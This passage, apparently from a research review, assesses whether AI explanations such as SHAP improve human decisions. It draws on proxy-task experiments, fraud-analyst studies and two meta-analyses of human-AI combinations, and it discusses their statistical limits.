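This proxy differs from forward simulation because participants earned points for choosing the right article, regardless of which one the AI preferred. It kept the structure of the real decision but simplified the documents and required less expertise. SHAP probably failed because it highlighted what mattered to the AI rather than what distinguished the articles. In an example about a volcanic eruption in Chile, the detail that identified the correct article was a rise in river levels. Highlighting similar sentences made that detail stand out, but SHAP's highlights didn't.

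The results of this stage can't yet be compared with results from real meta-reviewers. In April 2023, Chen and Talwalkar wrote that they planned to test the successful highlights in more realistic peer-review settings, but no results seem to have been published. The project shows how researchers can use a proxy to select promising aids, but it doesn't show whether this proxy selected the right ones.

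Its ranking may not carry over to real reviewer assignments. To give each question only one right answer, the researchers added a detail to the summary that appeared only in the correct article. A method that looks for sentences resembling the summary is well suited to finding that detail, but a good reviewer may never have written a sentence that resembles the submitted paper. Real assignments also have no single right answer, since several people may be suitable and a paper usually needs more than one reviewer.

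SHAP is the only method both projects tested. It lowered the online workers' accuracy by 11 points on hard questions, while the fraud analysts' accuracy barely changed and their decisions took longer. Expertise may have helped the analysts resist poor explanations better than the online workers did, but the tasks are so different that this is only a guess.

### What the pooled studies found

*Meta-analyses* combine the results of many experiments, which reduces the influence of any one unusual group of participants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as in most real-time oversight.

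On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison:

| | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | +0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
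| Compared with the better of person and AI | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence suggests that adding an explanation does not reliably improve decisions. But it is less conclusive about explanations than the total of 106 experiments might suggest, because it compares results across experiments that also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. If we treat the two groups of results as independent, the difference between them in the second comparison has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations, so explanations could still have a useful benefit or do substantial harm.

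The average also combines every type of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that some of them work. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The pooled average is of little use to an employer choosing an interface, who needs to know how well a particular explanation works for a particular job.

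People's ability to do the task without the AI mattered much more than explanations did. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People who know a subject well are probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong, as in the example of Person A.

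Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots. People with an AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

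That comparison can't show whether explanations helped people catch errors. Suppose people get 60% of cases right on their own and the AI gets 80%. If explanations persuaded people to accept every answer, their accuracy would rise by 20 percentage points, but they would catch none of the AI's errors. In the study with the invented AI, Theta, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

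A study of surgery has a similar gap. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with neither. They never saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

*AutoAnalysis* also tested many characteristics of the studies separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and treats these results as exploratory. Explanations may have been more common in experiments where the AI was more useful for other reasons. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance on its own, which an employer needs to decide whether a human reviewer adds anything. The agents that collected the data may also have made mistakes, and only 30 papers at each stage were checked by hand.

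The two analyses give conflicting evidence on whether online workers can stand in for professionals. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants. If that difference is real, studies with online workers may underestimate how much an AI helps people on the job. However, the two groups may have done different tasks, which could explain the difference.

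Neither analysis compared performance on a proxy task with performance on the real job, so neither measures predictive validity. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used a single measure of overall accuracy, which can hide rare but serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of mistake is, as the second fraud study did.

Pooled evidence about explanations is still sparse. *AutoAnalysis* treats them as one characteristic among many, though *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites a separate meta-analysis of how explanations affect people's performance. Direct replications, which keep a study's design and recruit new participants, would help to separate real effects from chance. The fraud researchers instead kept the participants and changed the design. In two other recent checks on earlier work, Guo and colleagues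 reanalysed existing data and Poché and colleagues reran prediction tests with language models, so neither was a direct replication with people. To find out why the fraud results changed, researchers could recruit new analysts, randomise the order of the conditions, and vary the fraud rate while keeping everything else the same.
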